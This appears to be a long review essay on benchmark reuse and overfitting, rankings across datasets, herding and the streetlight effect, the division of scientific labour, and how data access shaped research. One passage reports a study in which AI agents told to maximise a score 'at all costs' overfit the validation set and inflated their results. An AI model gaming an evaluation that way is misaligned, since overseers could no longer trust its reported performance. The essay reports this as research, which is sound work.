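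The Ladder would leave the attacker with far fewer useful random guesses. Her second submission has a one in two chance of beating the first, her third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on, so only about ten of 10,000 submissions would set a record, even without the margin. She would have about ten lucky guesses to combine instead of 5,000, and her false gain would fall from about 21 points to about three. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the record are following the Ladder without knowing it.

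*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation, that most models make the same mistakes. In pairwise comparisons of 66 ImageNet models, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the pictures on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Similar models all benefit when a test set happens to contain easy pictures, so testing another such model adds little chance of a lucky score.

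Similarity between models also helps explain why rankings are steadier than scores. Suppose one model beats another by one point on 10,000 pictures, and the two are either both right or both wrong on 85% of them. On the remaining 1,500 pictures, the leader got 800 right and the other got 700. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about once in a hundred tests. If the models agreed on just 62% of the pictures, they would differ on 3,800, and a one-point gap would arise by chance about once in ten tests.

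If these explanations are right, test sets have stayed reliable partly because researchers build on the current leading model and produce similar ones, a habit that critics of herding dislike. If the field tried a wider range of methods, its test sets might become unreliable sooner and need replacing more often. That drawback would probably be modest, since a new test set usually costs much less than a decade of research.

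*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that reusing a test set causes less overfitting when the benchmark has many classes. A random guess is right half the time with two classes but only once in a thousand with ImageNet's 1,000, so someone who guesses labels to game the test set learns much less from each score.

Another possibility is that successful methods are simple to describe. If an expert who had never seen the test scores could rebuild a model from a description of 100 bits, such a description could pick out only 2¹⁰⁰ models. For that many models and ImageNet's 50,000 pictures, the formula for models fixed in advance gives a margin of 2.7 points, however many models the researchers tried along the way. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) proposed this way of estimating overfitting.

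Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea with AI agents, whose memory an experimenter can erase. One agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, seeing its validation score each time. Another agent summarised the method in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% at 38 of the 41 stages tested, across eight datasets.

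Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. Fresh agents couldn't reproduce any of these inflated results, even from 128-token summaries. The agents can evidently overfit under these conditions, but they didn't when they saw only scores and had neutral instructions. It is less clear whether human researchers under pressure to publish behave more like the agents with neutral instructions.

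The Ladder explanation also has a weakness, because it assumes a single record to beat. Many newer benchmarks report several scores at once, so a model can be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches about that logarithm, the test set may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, as it does without the Ladder.

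Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, with five to ten tasks each, by submitting thousands of random combinations of two existing models. In some trials, the attacker learned only when a submission set a new record for the overall average. In others, the attacker saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. With the overall record alone, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. With the fuller feedback, this happened in 95%. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary research.

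### The benchmark lottery

The replication studies kept the task roughly the same and changed the data. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) changed the tasks instead. It took the scores of more than 55 models on the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE and re-ranked the models using only some of the tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 gave a different list of the top three.

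Benchmark designers also decide how to combine the scores. Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging favours all-round models, which may not be what users want. For example, a model that scored 81 on each of four tasks would average higher than one that scored 90 on three and 50 on the fourth, by 81 to 80, but the latter would be better for anyone who doesn't need the fourth task.

Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method needs luck as well as merit. It has to suit the tasks the community has adopted and arrive when the available techniques and software can support it. They use the term "rigging the lottery" for picking datasets on which one's own method does well, which researchers can do in fields without standard benchmarks, such as recommender systems.

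These results differ from those in ImageNot, where nine models kept their exact order on a very different dataset, probably because the models on SuperGLUE were much closer together. Most were variants of one design, the transformer, with changes to details such as how each layer processes its inputs. The ImageNot designs ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet. A small disturbance is enough to reorder nearly tied models. On the new ImageNet test set, too, the top few models changed places while the broad order stayed the same.

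Changing the task also seems to matter. Dehghani and colleagues report similar disagreement on a suite of 19 visual tasks that includes medical scans, satellite pictures and ordinary photographs. ImageNot changed the photographs and the classes but kept the task of naming what a picture shows.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Large gains in naming the contents of photographs carry over to other photographs, but a narrow lead over similar models often doesn't, and a lead on one kind of task may not hold on another. To find out whether narrow leads or differences between tasks matter more, researchers could train the nine ImageNot designs on all 19 visual tasks. If the designs ranked in mostly the same order across tasks, near-ties would be the more likely explanation for SuperGLUE's many winners.

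### What a score can support

Even if a ranking of models holds on new pictures, the benchmark may measure something narrower than the ability it is meant to test. Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet to show how much has to be true before a high score is evidence that a model recognises objects. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. The yearly contest counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. For a picture of a dog sitting on a street, a model might guess three breeds of dog, a mailbox and a street sign. The contest could mark that answer wrong even if all five guesses were reasonable.

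Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the order of models stays largely the same whether researchers count one guess, five guesses or every plausible label. The size of the gap between two models depends more on this choice.

ImageNet's labels became a bigger problem as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels that allowed several right answers per picture. Among the less accurate half of the models tested, a higher score on the original labels reliably meant a higher score on the new ones, but the relationship was weaker among the more accurate half. Several of the best models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Early gains on ImageNet therefore look more trustworthy than later ones, some of which may have come from learning the original labellers' habits and mistakes.

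### Methods that nobody tried

Every study of ranking transfer compares only methods that already exist. Suppose researchers try ten of 100 possible methods at random, and a benchmark ranks those ten correctly for every dataset. On average, about eight of the 90 untried methods would still beat the best of the ten. The replication studies would look just as reassuring as if researchers had tried all 100.

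The methods in these studies were not a random sample either. They came from published papers and, in most cases, maintained code. If a design suited ImageNot but did badly on ImageNet in 2014, its inventors probably dropped it, so it wouldn't have been among the nine.

Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that the field could have made the same improvements if ImageNot had been its benchmark. Their experiment supports part of that claim, because those nine designs would have ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet if somebody had proposed them. It doesn't show whether researchers working on ImageNot would have proposed the same designs, or what else they might have found. Dehghani and colleagues raise the same doubt when they ask how much progress the field could have made by putting equal time, talent and computing into a different class of models.

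Researchers could at least retest the designs that lost on ImageNet from 2012 to 2017 by training them alongside the winners on ImageNot and on several tasks less similar to ImageNet. If some of them beat the winners there, critics would have specific examples of good methods that were dropped because of a benchmark.

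## How a known success can reduce exploration

Tests on new data can only compare methods that somebody has tried. Whether benchmarks discourage people from trying other methods depends partly on how researchers respond when they learn that one method already works fairly well. Hoelzemann and colleagues studied this response with a mathematical model, a laboratory experiment and forty years of genetics research. They found that news of a moderate success can stop people from looking for a bigger one. They call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

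### The model

A group of players chooses among several projects, with at least as many players as projects. Each project has a low, medium or high value. The players know how common each value is, but not which project has which value.

The game lasts two periods. In each period the players choose projects one after another, and they can see what earlier players chose but not what those choices earned. At the end of the period, everyone learns the value of every chosen project. Each player earns the total value of her two choices, however many others choose the same projects.

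If the players start with no information, all the projects look equally good. They spread out in the first period, because trying a new project is no worse for a player than duplicating somebody else's, and the group learns more. In the second period they all move to the best project they have found.

Now suppose everyone learns the value of one project before the game starts. If it is low, the players avoid that project and explore the rest. If it is high, they all take it and have no reason to explore. A medium value is the harmful case. A player who explores will probably earn less in the first period, but she may find something better for the second, which everyone else can then take too. When the medium project is good enough, each player would rather take it and leave the exploring to others, so nobody explores.

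A player in the model would take the medium project even if she were alone. She isn't making a mistake or assuming that others know better. Economists would call this "spurious" herding, which is often efficient. It is inefficient here because exploring would have produced information for the whole group.

### An example with five players

Suppose five players face five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.3, and 10 with probability 0.1. An unknown project is therefore worth 2.2 on average.

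With no information, each player tries a different project and expects to earn 2.2 in the first period. The chance that at least one of the five projects is worth 10 is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

There is also a 0.51 chance that the best project is worth 4, and a 0.08 chance that all five are worthless. Each player therefore expects about 0.41 × 10 + 0.51 × 4 ≈ 6.15 in the second period, and about 8.35 in total.

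If the players know from the start that one project is worth 4, a player who takes it in both periods earns 8. A player who explores expects to earn 2.2 in the first period. In the second, she has a 10% chance of earning 10 and otherwise takes the project worth 4, so she expects to earn 4.6. Her expected total is 6.8, so she doesn't explore. Everyone earns 8, and the chance of finding a top project falls from 41% to zero.

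An explorer gives up 1.8 in the first period and gains only 0.6 in the second. But each of the other four players also gains 0.6, so the group gains 3.0, more than the 1.8 the explorer gives up. If four players agreed to explore the four unknown projects, the group would average about 8.62 per player and find a top project 34% of the time. The information harms the group only because no player has enough reason to explore for the others' benefit.

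With these probabilities, news of a medium project stops all exploration only if the project is worth more than about 2.5. Below that value, at least one player gains by exploring, even if she considers only her own interests. If the project is worth more than about 4.3, taking it twice earns more on average than starting with no information, although the group still gives up its chance of a top project.

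In this example, revealing a project at random would raise average earnings from 8.35 to about 9.05, because the revealed project is sometimes worth 10. But it would lower the chance that the group ends up with a top project, from 41% to 31%. Whether the information helps therefore depends on how much we value rare breakthroughs compared with steady gains.

The players also have only one period in which to benefit from a discovery. If the game had nine more periods after the first, exploring once at the start would still reduce a player's payoff by 1.8 in that period, but it would add 5.4 over the later ones. She would explore if nobody else did, though she would still prefer someone else to do it. The two-period game therefore fits a researcher whose contract ends next year better than it fits a field that lasts for decades.

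### The experiment

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model online in December 2024 with 180 participants, mainly students in Vienna. In groups of five, they searched five mountains for gems and played for real money. Each mountain hid a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), with values such as 1, 6 and 11. In some rounds, the players learned at the start what one mountain contained.

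The table gives the averages for the main version of the game, in which any number of players could share a mountain without reducing its value. The last column covers only rounds that had at least one diamond.

| What players learned at the start | Earnings, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Rounds in which the group found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
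| Location of a topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Location of a ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Location of a diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, the researchers estimate that showing players a ruby lowered the group's earnings by about 5% and its chance of finding a diamond by 56 percentage points. Groups that saw a ruby earned more than uninformed groups in the first period, but earned less in the second, and the shortfall was larger than the early gain.

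Players explored more than the model predicts. If they had all maximised their expected earnings, groups that saw a ruby would not have explored and would never have found a diamond. Players who were more tolerant of risk were more likely to ignore the ruby, so having a mix of players gave groups some protection against settling for it. A research field presumably also has risk-tolerant people, as long as it doesn't push them out.

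This experiment is good evidence that a known success can reduce exploration, because the experimenters controlled what each group knew. It is weaker evidence about how large the effect is in science. The players knew that a fifth of the mountains hid diamonds and what a diamond was worth, whereas researchers rarely know how many better methods remain to be found.

### Genes and diseases

Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for evidence in real research on the genes that cause disease. Humans have more than 19,000 protein-coding genes, too many for researchers to study for every disease. A public database, DisGeNET, scores each pairing of a gene and a disease by the strength of the published evidence. Hoelzemann's team called the bottom 60% of pairings low-value, the next 30% medium-value and the top 10% high-value, and counted the discovery of a high-value gene as a breakthrough.

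In 1982 scientists found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. The link attracted follow-up work, and scientists didn't find the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, received a similar number of papers, but early research found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

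The study compared 3,864 diseases by the best gene known for each before 2000. Diseases with a medium-value gene were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only low-value genes, and their breakthroughs took an average of 2.8 years longer.

These headline figures depend on which diseases the study includes. They match the results for diseases with more than 25 papers. The effects are smaller, at 10.5 points and 1.7 years, in the paper's main table, which covers diseases with at least ten papers. When the researchers included every disease with more than five papers, the difference in breakthroughs was about four points, which could be due to chance.

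Diseases with a promising early gene might also differ from the others in ways that affect later discoveries. To address this, the researchers used an instrumental variable based on mouse genes. A human gene is cheaper to study if mice have a close counterpart, so scientists tend to study such genes first. For each disease, the researchers calculated what share of the candidate genes with mouse counterparts were medium-value, which was 7 of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome. A higher share makes an early medium-value discovery more likely, and the researchers used only the variation in early discoveries that came from differences in this share.

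This method gives very large estimates, with an early medium-value gene lowering the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delaying it by almost 16 years. But the mouse comparison doesn't settle whether the early find is the cause. The estimates come from comparing these diseases with all the others, including those that had already had a breakthrough by 2000. A disease with many medium-value genes among its mouse counterparts may also have fewer excellent ones to find. And DisGeNET's score rises with the number of papers on a gene and with evidence from mice, so it partly measures how much scientists have already studied the gene.

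A further check included only diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, since these must have had a high-value gene to find. The estimated delay fell to about nine months, a delay that could be due to chance. But this check may understate the effect because it excludes any disease for which herding prevented a breakthrough altogether.

The change in exploration over time is more persuasive evidence. Exploration of new genes wasn't declining before scientists found a disease's first medium-value gene, but afterwards the number of new genes studied per paper fell by about 24% of its average. This suggests that a moderate success narrows the search, even if its effect on breakthroughs is uncertain.

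### When followers earn less

In the basic model, every follower collects a project's full value. Hoelzemann and colleagues also considered rivalry, in which only the first few players to choose a project earn anything from it. If three of the five players in the earlier example can share the project worth 4, the other two have to explore, and the chance of finding a top project rises from zero to 19%. If only one player can collect, the other four explore and the chance is 34%.

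In versions of the experiment with 120 rounds each, showing three players a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 points when they could share a mountain. It also reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, though the evidence for this was weak. When only one player could profit from each mountain, showing the group a ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery.

The genetics results don't clearly fit this pattern. Among the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, an early medium-value gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points. The estimate for the quarter with the most researchers was only four points, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be larger than in the first group. The estimated delays were also almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

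### Is a leaderboard a streetlight?

None of this research was about machine learning. Applying it to benchmarks relies on an analogy in which researchers see from a leaderboard that one method is good enough and stop looking for a better one.

The analogy works well where researchers share code. Anyone can easily adopt the leading method, and a laboratory usually loses nothing when others use the same network. Someone who tries a new method bears the loss if it fails, but everyone can download it if it works. Followers in science also do fairly well. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate by Hill and Stein that follow-on projects get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that were first.

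But leaderboards also reward being first. A team that reproduces the best score doesn't set a record, so rivalry is strong on the leaderboard itself, and in the model, strong rivalry makes people explore.

However, players in the model can only take a known project or try an unknown one, whereas machine-learning researchers can also make a small change to the leading method and claim a new record. Rivalry may discourage them from copying the leader exactly but not lead them to try anything very different. That would fit what critics say about career incentives, but neither the model nor the experiment tests it.

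The experiment also didn't compare groups with and without a leaderboard. After the first period, even the groups that started with no information saw the exact value of every mountain they had tried, so every group in effect had a leaderboard, and some started with one score already posted. The results therefore give more support to delaying news of middling successes than to abolishing public scores. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is excellent.

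A score can also change what people believe is possible. The players knew how good a diamond was before the game started, but when a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, many researchers learned that a much better result was possible than they had expected. Such a result can draw people into a neglected area, even if it later leads them to crowd there.

*Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) describes a closer comparison, a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani in which 733 programmers competed to develop an algorithm under different rules about communication and disclosure. Those who competed without communicating tried much more diverse approaches. The experiment is more relevant to sharing methods than to publishing scores, and more diverse approaches don't by themselves produce a better algorithm.

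A small change to the gem experiment would test the analogy to benchmarks more directly. Players could polish a ruby to raise its value slightly each time, and only a new record would earn money. If they kept polishing instead of exploring the hidden mountains, that would show that the streetlight effect can persist even when people compete as they do on a leaderboard.

### How should a community divide its labour?

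In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asks how a scientific community should divide its members among competing methods. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses them. But only guesswork can reveal the structure, so the chemists never find it.

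Kitcher's point is that the best choice for each chemist can be a bad choice for the community. In one version of his model, the chance that method i succeeds with n people working on it is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Here pᵢ is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed.

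Suppose there are 20 chemists, p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.3 and k is 0.2. The community has a 49% chance of success if everyone uses the first method, and about a 70% chance if 11 use the first and nine use the second. The last few people on a crowded method add so little that they would raise the community's chance more by switching to the worse one.

Kitcher then asks what selfish chemists would do if the discoverer won a prize. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning, so people leave a crowded method when they would face fewer rivals on the other one. They settle with 14 on the first method and six on the second, which gives the community a 68% chance of success. That is nearly as good as the best division and much better than if everyone chose the better method on its merits.

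This is a good argument for rewarding people who solve a problem first, and it agrees with the effect of rivalry in the gem experiment. But Kitcher's prize goes only to whoever solves the whole problem. If the first method also earned regular small prizes, as a leading method can on a leaderboard, fewer people would switch to another.

Prizes also fail when a method needs many people before it has much chance of working. A chemist who switches alone achieves almost nothing, so nobody wants to switch first. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because they can move a whole team at once. A new kind of neural network that needs its own software and years of tuning might face the same obstacle, and perhaps only a large laboratory could overcome it.

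In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) studied how quickly people should adopt an organisation's shared beliefs. He simulated 50 people and a "code", the organisation's official view on 30 yes-or-no questions. The people gradually adopted the code's answers, while the code shifted towards the answers of people who had more correct answers than it did. Eventually everyone held the same answers, which were not always correct.

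In March's simulation, an organisation's knowledge ended up highest when its code of shared beliefs was updated quickly but individuals adopted the code's answers slowly. Adopting the code at once usually improves a person's own answers, but the code can be improved only by drawing on people whose answers differ from it. If we treat a leaderboard as the code, this result favours updating it quickly while researchers follow it slowly. However, March's simulated people never test their beliefs against reality, whereas researchers can run their own experiments.

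Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, found that a community can sometimes be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. For example, if ten doctors are testing two treatments and the better one does badly by chance, they may all abandon it when they hear the results and never learn that they were wrong. If results spread slowly, some doctors will keep using it long enough for its advantage to show. However, Zollman also found that more reliable communities take longer to reach the right answer.

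Sharing results may do less harm if people don't all copy the leader. In simulations from *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available. Adopting any better solution keeps several approaches in use for longer. A leaderboard could encourage this by drawing attention to a range of strong methods instead of only the record holder.

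These results don't show that keeping people apart is generally better. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that maintain diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Zollman (2025) concludes in an overview that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe. A network that helps people solve one kind of problem can hinder them on another.

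*The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) also provides evidence against a simple link between diversity and success. In its experiments, language models searched for scientific laws either independently or in communicating groups. The independent agents produced a median of 8.5 distinct kinds of formula per problem, while the communicating groups produced between two and seven. If communication affected quality by reducing diversity, quality should have changed with the number of kinds of formula. Across 100 problems, the two clearly changed together for only one of the three ways of connecting the agents. The researchers conclude that the data do not support the diversity explanation, but this check is exploratory because they ran it after seeing their main results.

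### Simulated monocultures

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates researchers who all get advice from the same AI system. In the simplest version, the system finds the researcher who is currently doing best and recommends part of that person's method to anyone who asks. This works much like a leaderboard with shared code.

Each of 100 simulated researchers has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. Ten are computational, such as how to analyse data, and ten are not, such as how to run a clinical trial. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that improves one strategy may weaken another. In each round, a researcher copies a more successful neighbour, changes one decision within her own expertise, or asks the AI. She keeps the change only if her results improve. The AI recommends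 the most successful researcher's ten computational decisions, whatever the researcher asking has chosen for the other ten.

This advice reduced the diversity of strategies by about 25% on average. Whether that did harm depended mainly on how far researchers could solve the two halves of the problem separately. When at least 80% of the dependencies lay within the same half, light or moderate use of the AI improved the community's final results. At 70% or less, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse.

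The effect of the AI's advice also depended on expertise, meaning how many of the 20 decisions researchers could explore themselves. Those who could explore only five kept a small gain. Those who could explore 15 improved quickly at first but often ended up worse off than a community without AI, because the early gains led them to settle on one good strategy before they had found better ones. A few years of rapidly rising scores would therefore not show that convergence had been good for a field in the long run.

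In this simulation, convergence helps most when people can reuse part of a method without changing the rest, and when they couldn't easily have found that part themselves. Some machine learning techniques seem to fit this description. If a better training procedure improves almost any network, researchers lose little by all adopting it. A design that works well only with particular data or hardware is riskier to copy, because it may be wrong for a different problem.

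Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two ways of preserving diversity. In the first, the AI recommended the choices of a researcher picked at random from the top tenth, instead of always recommending the leader's. This helped only when the problem divided cleanly. In the second, the AI recommended the single computational change that would most improve each researcher's own strategy. This helped with a wider range of problems and, with light use, preserved or slightly increased diversity. The gains grew when researchers spent more of their own effort on decisions the AI couldn't help with. But the second approach relies on the very generous assumption that the AI can identify the best change from the start.

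A single system can also contain variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider employers who all use the same hiring algorithm. They argue that one algorithm tends to explore less than several different ones of similar quality, because it favours familiar kinds of candidate. However, an algorithm that combines the different ones can do at least as well as using them separately, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice.

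## What opening data does to research

News of a success can draw researchers into the same line of research. But a public dataset also gives them material to work with, which could have the opposite effect if newcomers use it to ask their own questions. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, come close to measuring what a single dataset did for machine learning. They used interviews, a survey and citation counts to study CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures.

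### How CIFAR-10 became a testing ground

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds risky basic research, began supporting a group led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Hinton believed in neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. In August 2008, students at the group's summer school spent some of their time labelling pictures by hand. The pictures came from a collection of 80 million that software had gathered from search engines, whose labels were too unreliable for experiments on recognising objects. The hand-labelled pictures went online in 2009, free to anyone.

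Souza and colleagues interviewed seven people, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in the CIFAR programme, and Rob Fergus, who helped write the labelling software. LeCun and Fergus said that CIFAR-10 filled a gap between MNIST, which contained only handwritten digits, and ImageNet, which was too big for quick experiments. CIFAR-10 had photographs of real objects, like ImageNet, but the same number of classes as MNIST and about as many examples, so researchers could start from network designs they already had. CIFAR-100 divided the same number of pictures among 100 classes. Bengio recalled that it was much harder and less used.

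A researcher with an idea for a deeper network could train it on CIFAR-10, check the score, change something and try again. Only the designs that did well were worth the expense of training on ImageNet. Bengio said researchers discovered "architecture tricks" this way, and that Alex Krizhevsky then applied them to ImageNet. Krizhevsky, who had created CIFAR-10 with Hinton and Vinod Nair, built AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Fergus wasn't sure AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10. This way of working depends on results from small pictures being a good guide to results on large ones. Fergus said they were, which fits the evidence that models tend to keep their ranking from one image dataset to another.

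Fergus remembered that every student could run CIFAR-10 on a laptop, more or less, but it is hard to say exactly how much the small dataset reduced the computing needed for each trial. One table in the paper gives an estimate of 230 days for a laptop to match human accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the text gives about ten seconds. The same table estimates that matching people on ImageNet takes 100,000 times as much computing.

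The interviews plausibly explain how a shared dataset can help people explore: when trials take less effort, people can run more of them. But Bengio and LeCun were leading members of the programme that produced the dataset, and CIFAR partly funded the study. Souza and colleagues could not interview the dataset's three creators. Another group might also have made something similar soon, since the labelling took students only part of a summer school.

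One detail of this history supports the critics of benchmarks. Melvin Silverman, CIFAR's former vice-president of research, recalled that the members of Hinton's group had nobody to talk to in their departments. They came together because a funder supported an unfashionable idea years before they had a winning ImageNet score to justify it.

### What users said

Souza and colleagues also emailed a survey to 3,033 researchers whose papers mentioned the CIFAR datasets, and 295 completed it. (The main text gives the response rate as 9.4%, but the appendix gives 9.7%, which matches these counts.) Of those who replied, 76% called CIFAR-10 very or extremely important for the development of deep learning.

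That percentage is weak evidence of the dataset's importance, because the survey went only to people who had used it or written about it. The respondents' papers also dated from 2016 or later, so many of them may have entered the field after deep learning had become dominant.

About 90% of respondents said that availability and the ability to compare results were very or extremely important reasons for choosing CIFAR-10, while 72% said this of the quality of its labels and 66% of the number of images. Nearly two-thirds had first come across the dataset as students. The answers about comparison are fairly direct evidence that researchers' choices depend on what others use, but they don't show that this harmed the field.

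### What the citations show

The largest part of the study covers 28,393 papers from 2010 to 2022 that named at least one labelled dataset in their title, abstract or keywords. Souza and colleagues compared the papers that named CIFAR-10 with the others, adjusting for the year, the field, the type of publication, the number of authors and several other features. In simplified form, their model is

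expected citations = exp(βC + other terms)

where C is 1 if a paper names only CIFAR-10 and 0 if it doesn't name it. A second such term covers papers that name CIFAR-10 along with other datasets. A β of 0.692, the estimate for early patent citations, means that papers naming only CIFAR-10 had e^0.692, or about 2.0, times as many citations as similar papers that didn't name it.

The table converts the main estimates into percentage differences from similar papers that didn't name CIFAR-10.

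| Citations from | Published | Papers naming only CIFAR-10 | Papers naming CIFAR-10 and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 2010–2014 | +100% | +40% (could be chance) |
| Patents | 2015–2022 | +44% (weak evidence) | −2% (could be chance) |
| Scientific papers | 2010–2014 | +64% | +182% |
| Scientific papers | 2015–2022 | −5% (could be chance) | −29% |

Souza and colleagues split the papers at the end of 2014 because by then the best models misclassified only 3% to 4% of CIFAR-10's pictures, compared with about 6% for people. They suggest that the dataset mattered less to scientists after that but remained useful to companies that wanted quick, cheap experiments. The scientific citations fit this account, but the evidence on later patents is weak.

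The 29% shortfall may have more to do with ImageNet than with CIFAR-10. Papers that named ImageNet were popular in those years, and the first comparison grouped them with all the other papers. When the researchers estimated ImageNet's effect separately, the shortfall shrank to about 19%, which could be due to chance.

The early estimates rest on little data. Only about 1,700 of the papers date from 2010 to 2014, and 4.1% of the whole sample named only CIFAR-10. If the share was the same in the early years, the doubling in patent citations comes from around 70 papers. Early papers were cited by an average of about 0.5 patents each, so a doubling adds roughly one patent for every two papers. The researchers also excluded 23 papers with exceptionally many citations to keep them from dominating the averages. One of these, which introduced the ResNet network design, had 95,139 citations. Excluding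 them is reasonable for a study of typical papers, but it removes some of the breakthroughs that defenders of benchmarks most want to explain.

A bigger problem is that authors chose their own datasets. Someone testing a neural network in 2012 might well have picked CIFAR-10, and the paper might have drawn many citations because neural networks were about to become dominant, whichever dataset it used. The adjustments don't account for the method a paper studied, so they can't rule this out.

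Even a proven effect on citations would not settle whether shared datasets cause herding. If 200 teams made small changes to one network and cited each other, their papers would look influential even though they were similar. Souza and colleagues describe their study as primarily descriptive and leave it to future research to use outside shocks to the supply of datasets.

### Cheaper pictures of the Earth

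Economists have studied such shocks in other sciences, usually by comparing how research changed where access became easier with how it changed where it didn't. Suppose that after a price cut, the number of papers per year rises from 10 to 30 on the topics it affected and from 10 to 15 on similar topics it didn't. The first set would probably have gained about five papers anyway, so we credit the other 15 to the price cut. This works only if the two sets would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

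Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, used this method to study Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 the programme was privately run, an image cost $4,400, and buyers weren't allowed to share it. In 1995 the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A study of three places on two dates needs six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

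The price fell everywhere at once, so the researchers compared places that stood to benefit more with places that stood to benefit less. Clouds and technical faults had left some places with many clear images by 1985 and others with few, and cheaper access should help most where there are plenty of good images to buy. Relative to poorly covered places, the number of papers about well-covered places tripled after 1995, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. The sixfold rise is less impressive than it sounds, because there was only about one highly cited paper a year for every 500 places.

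Researchers at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries gained the most. Papers by newcomers to Landsat covered 3,982 places that nobody had studied with its images before, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one established user among their authors. Newcomers wrote more papers, but after adjusting for that, their papers were still 15% more likely to cover a new place. Their abstracts also contained more new words, 2.49 per paper compared with 1.73. Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of research in China on the freshwater snails that spread the disease schistosomiasis, a topic that Western scientists might have ignored.

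The evidence on variety is weaker than that on output, because it doesn't use the comparison between well-covered and poorly covered places. A larger literature will usually contain more new words, and countries such as China were publishing more in those years anyway. But neither fact easily explains why newcomers' papers were, on average, more novel than those of established users.

### Mice without a licence

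A study of laboratory mice gives stronger evidence on variety. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two methods of engineering mice. Scientists who wanted to use these mice were supposed to sign a licence that required annual reports on their experiments, limited sharing with colleagues, and entitled DuPont to revenue from any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to drop these conditions for academic researchers. After that, these researchers needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

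A fixed cost of access deters unusual projects most. Suppose getting a licence takes a laboratory $10,000 worth of money and effort. A safe follow-up study with a one in two chance of a result worth $100,000 is worth $50,000 on average, so the laboratory still goes ahead. An unusual project with a one in twenty chance of the same result is worth only $5,000 on average, so the laboratory drops it. If the data were open, the laboratory could try both.

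*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009 draft) tested whether this happened. Scientists who use a new kind of mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so the researchers tracked citations to 2,171 such papers. Of these, 130 described Cre-lox or Onco mice. Most of the others described "knock-out" mice, which were also patented, but the University of Utah had never enforced the patent.

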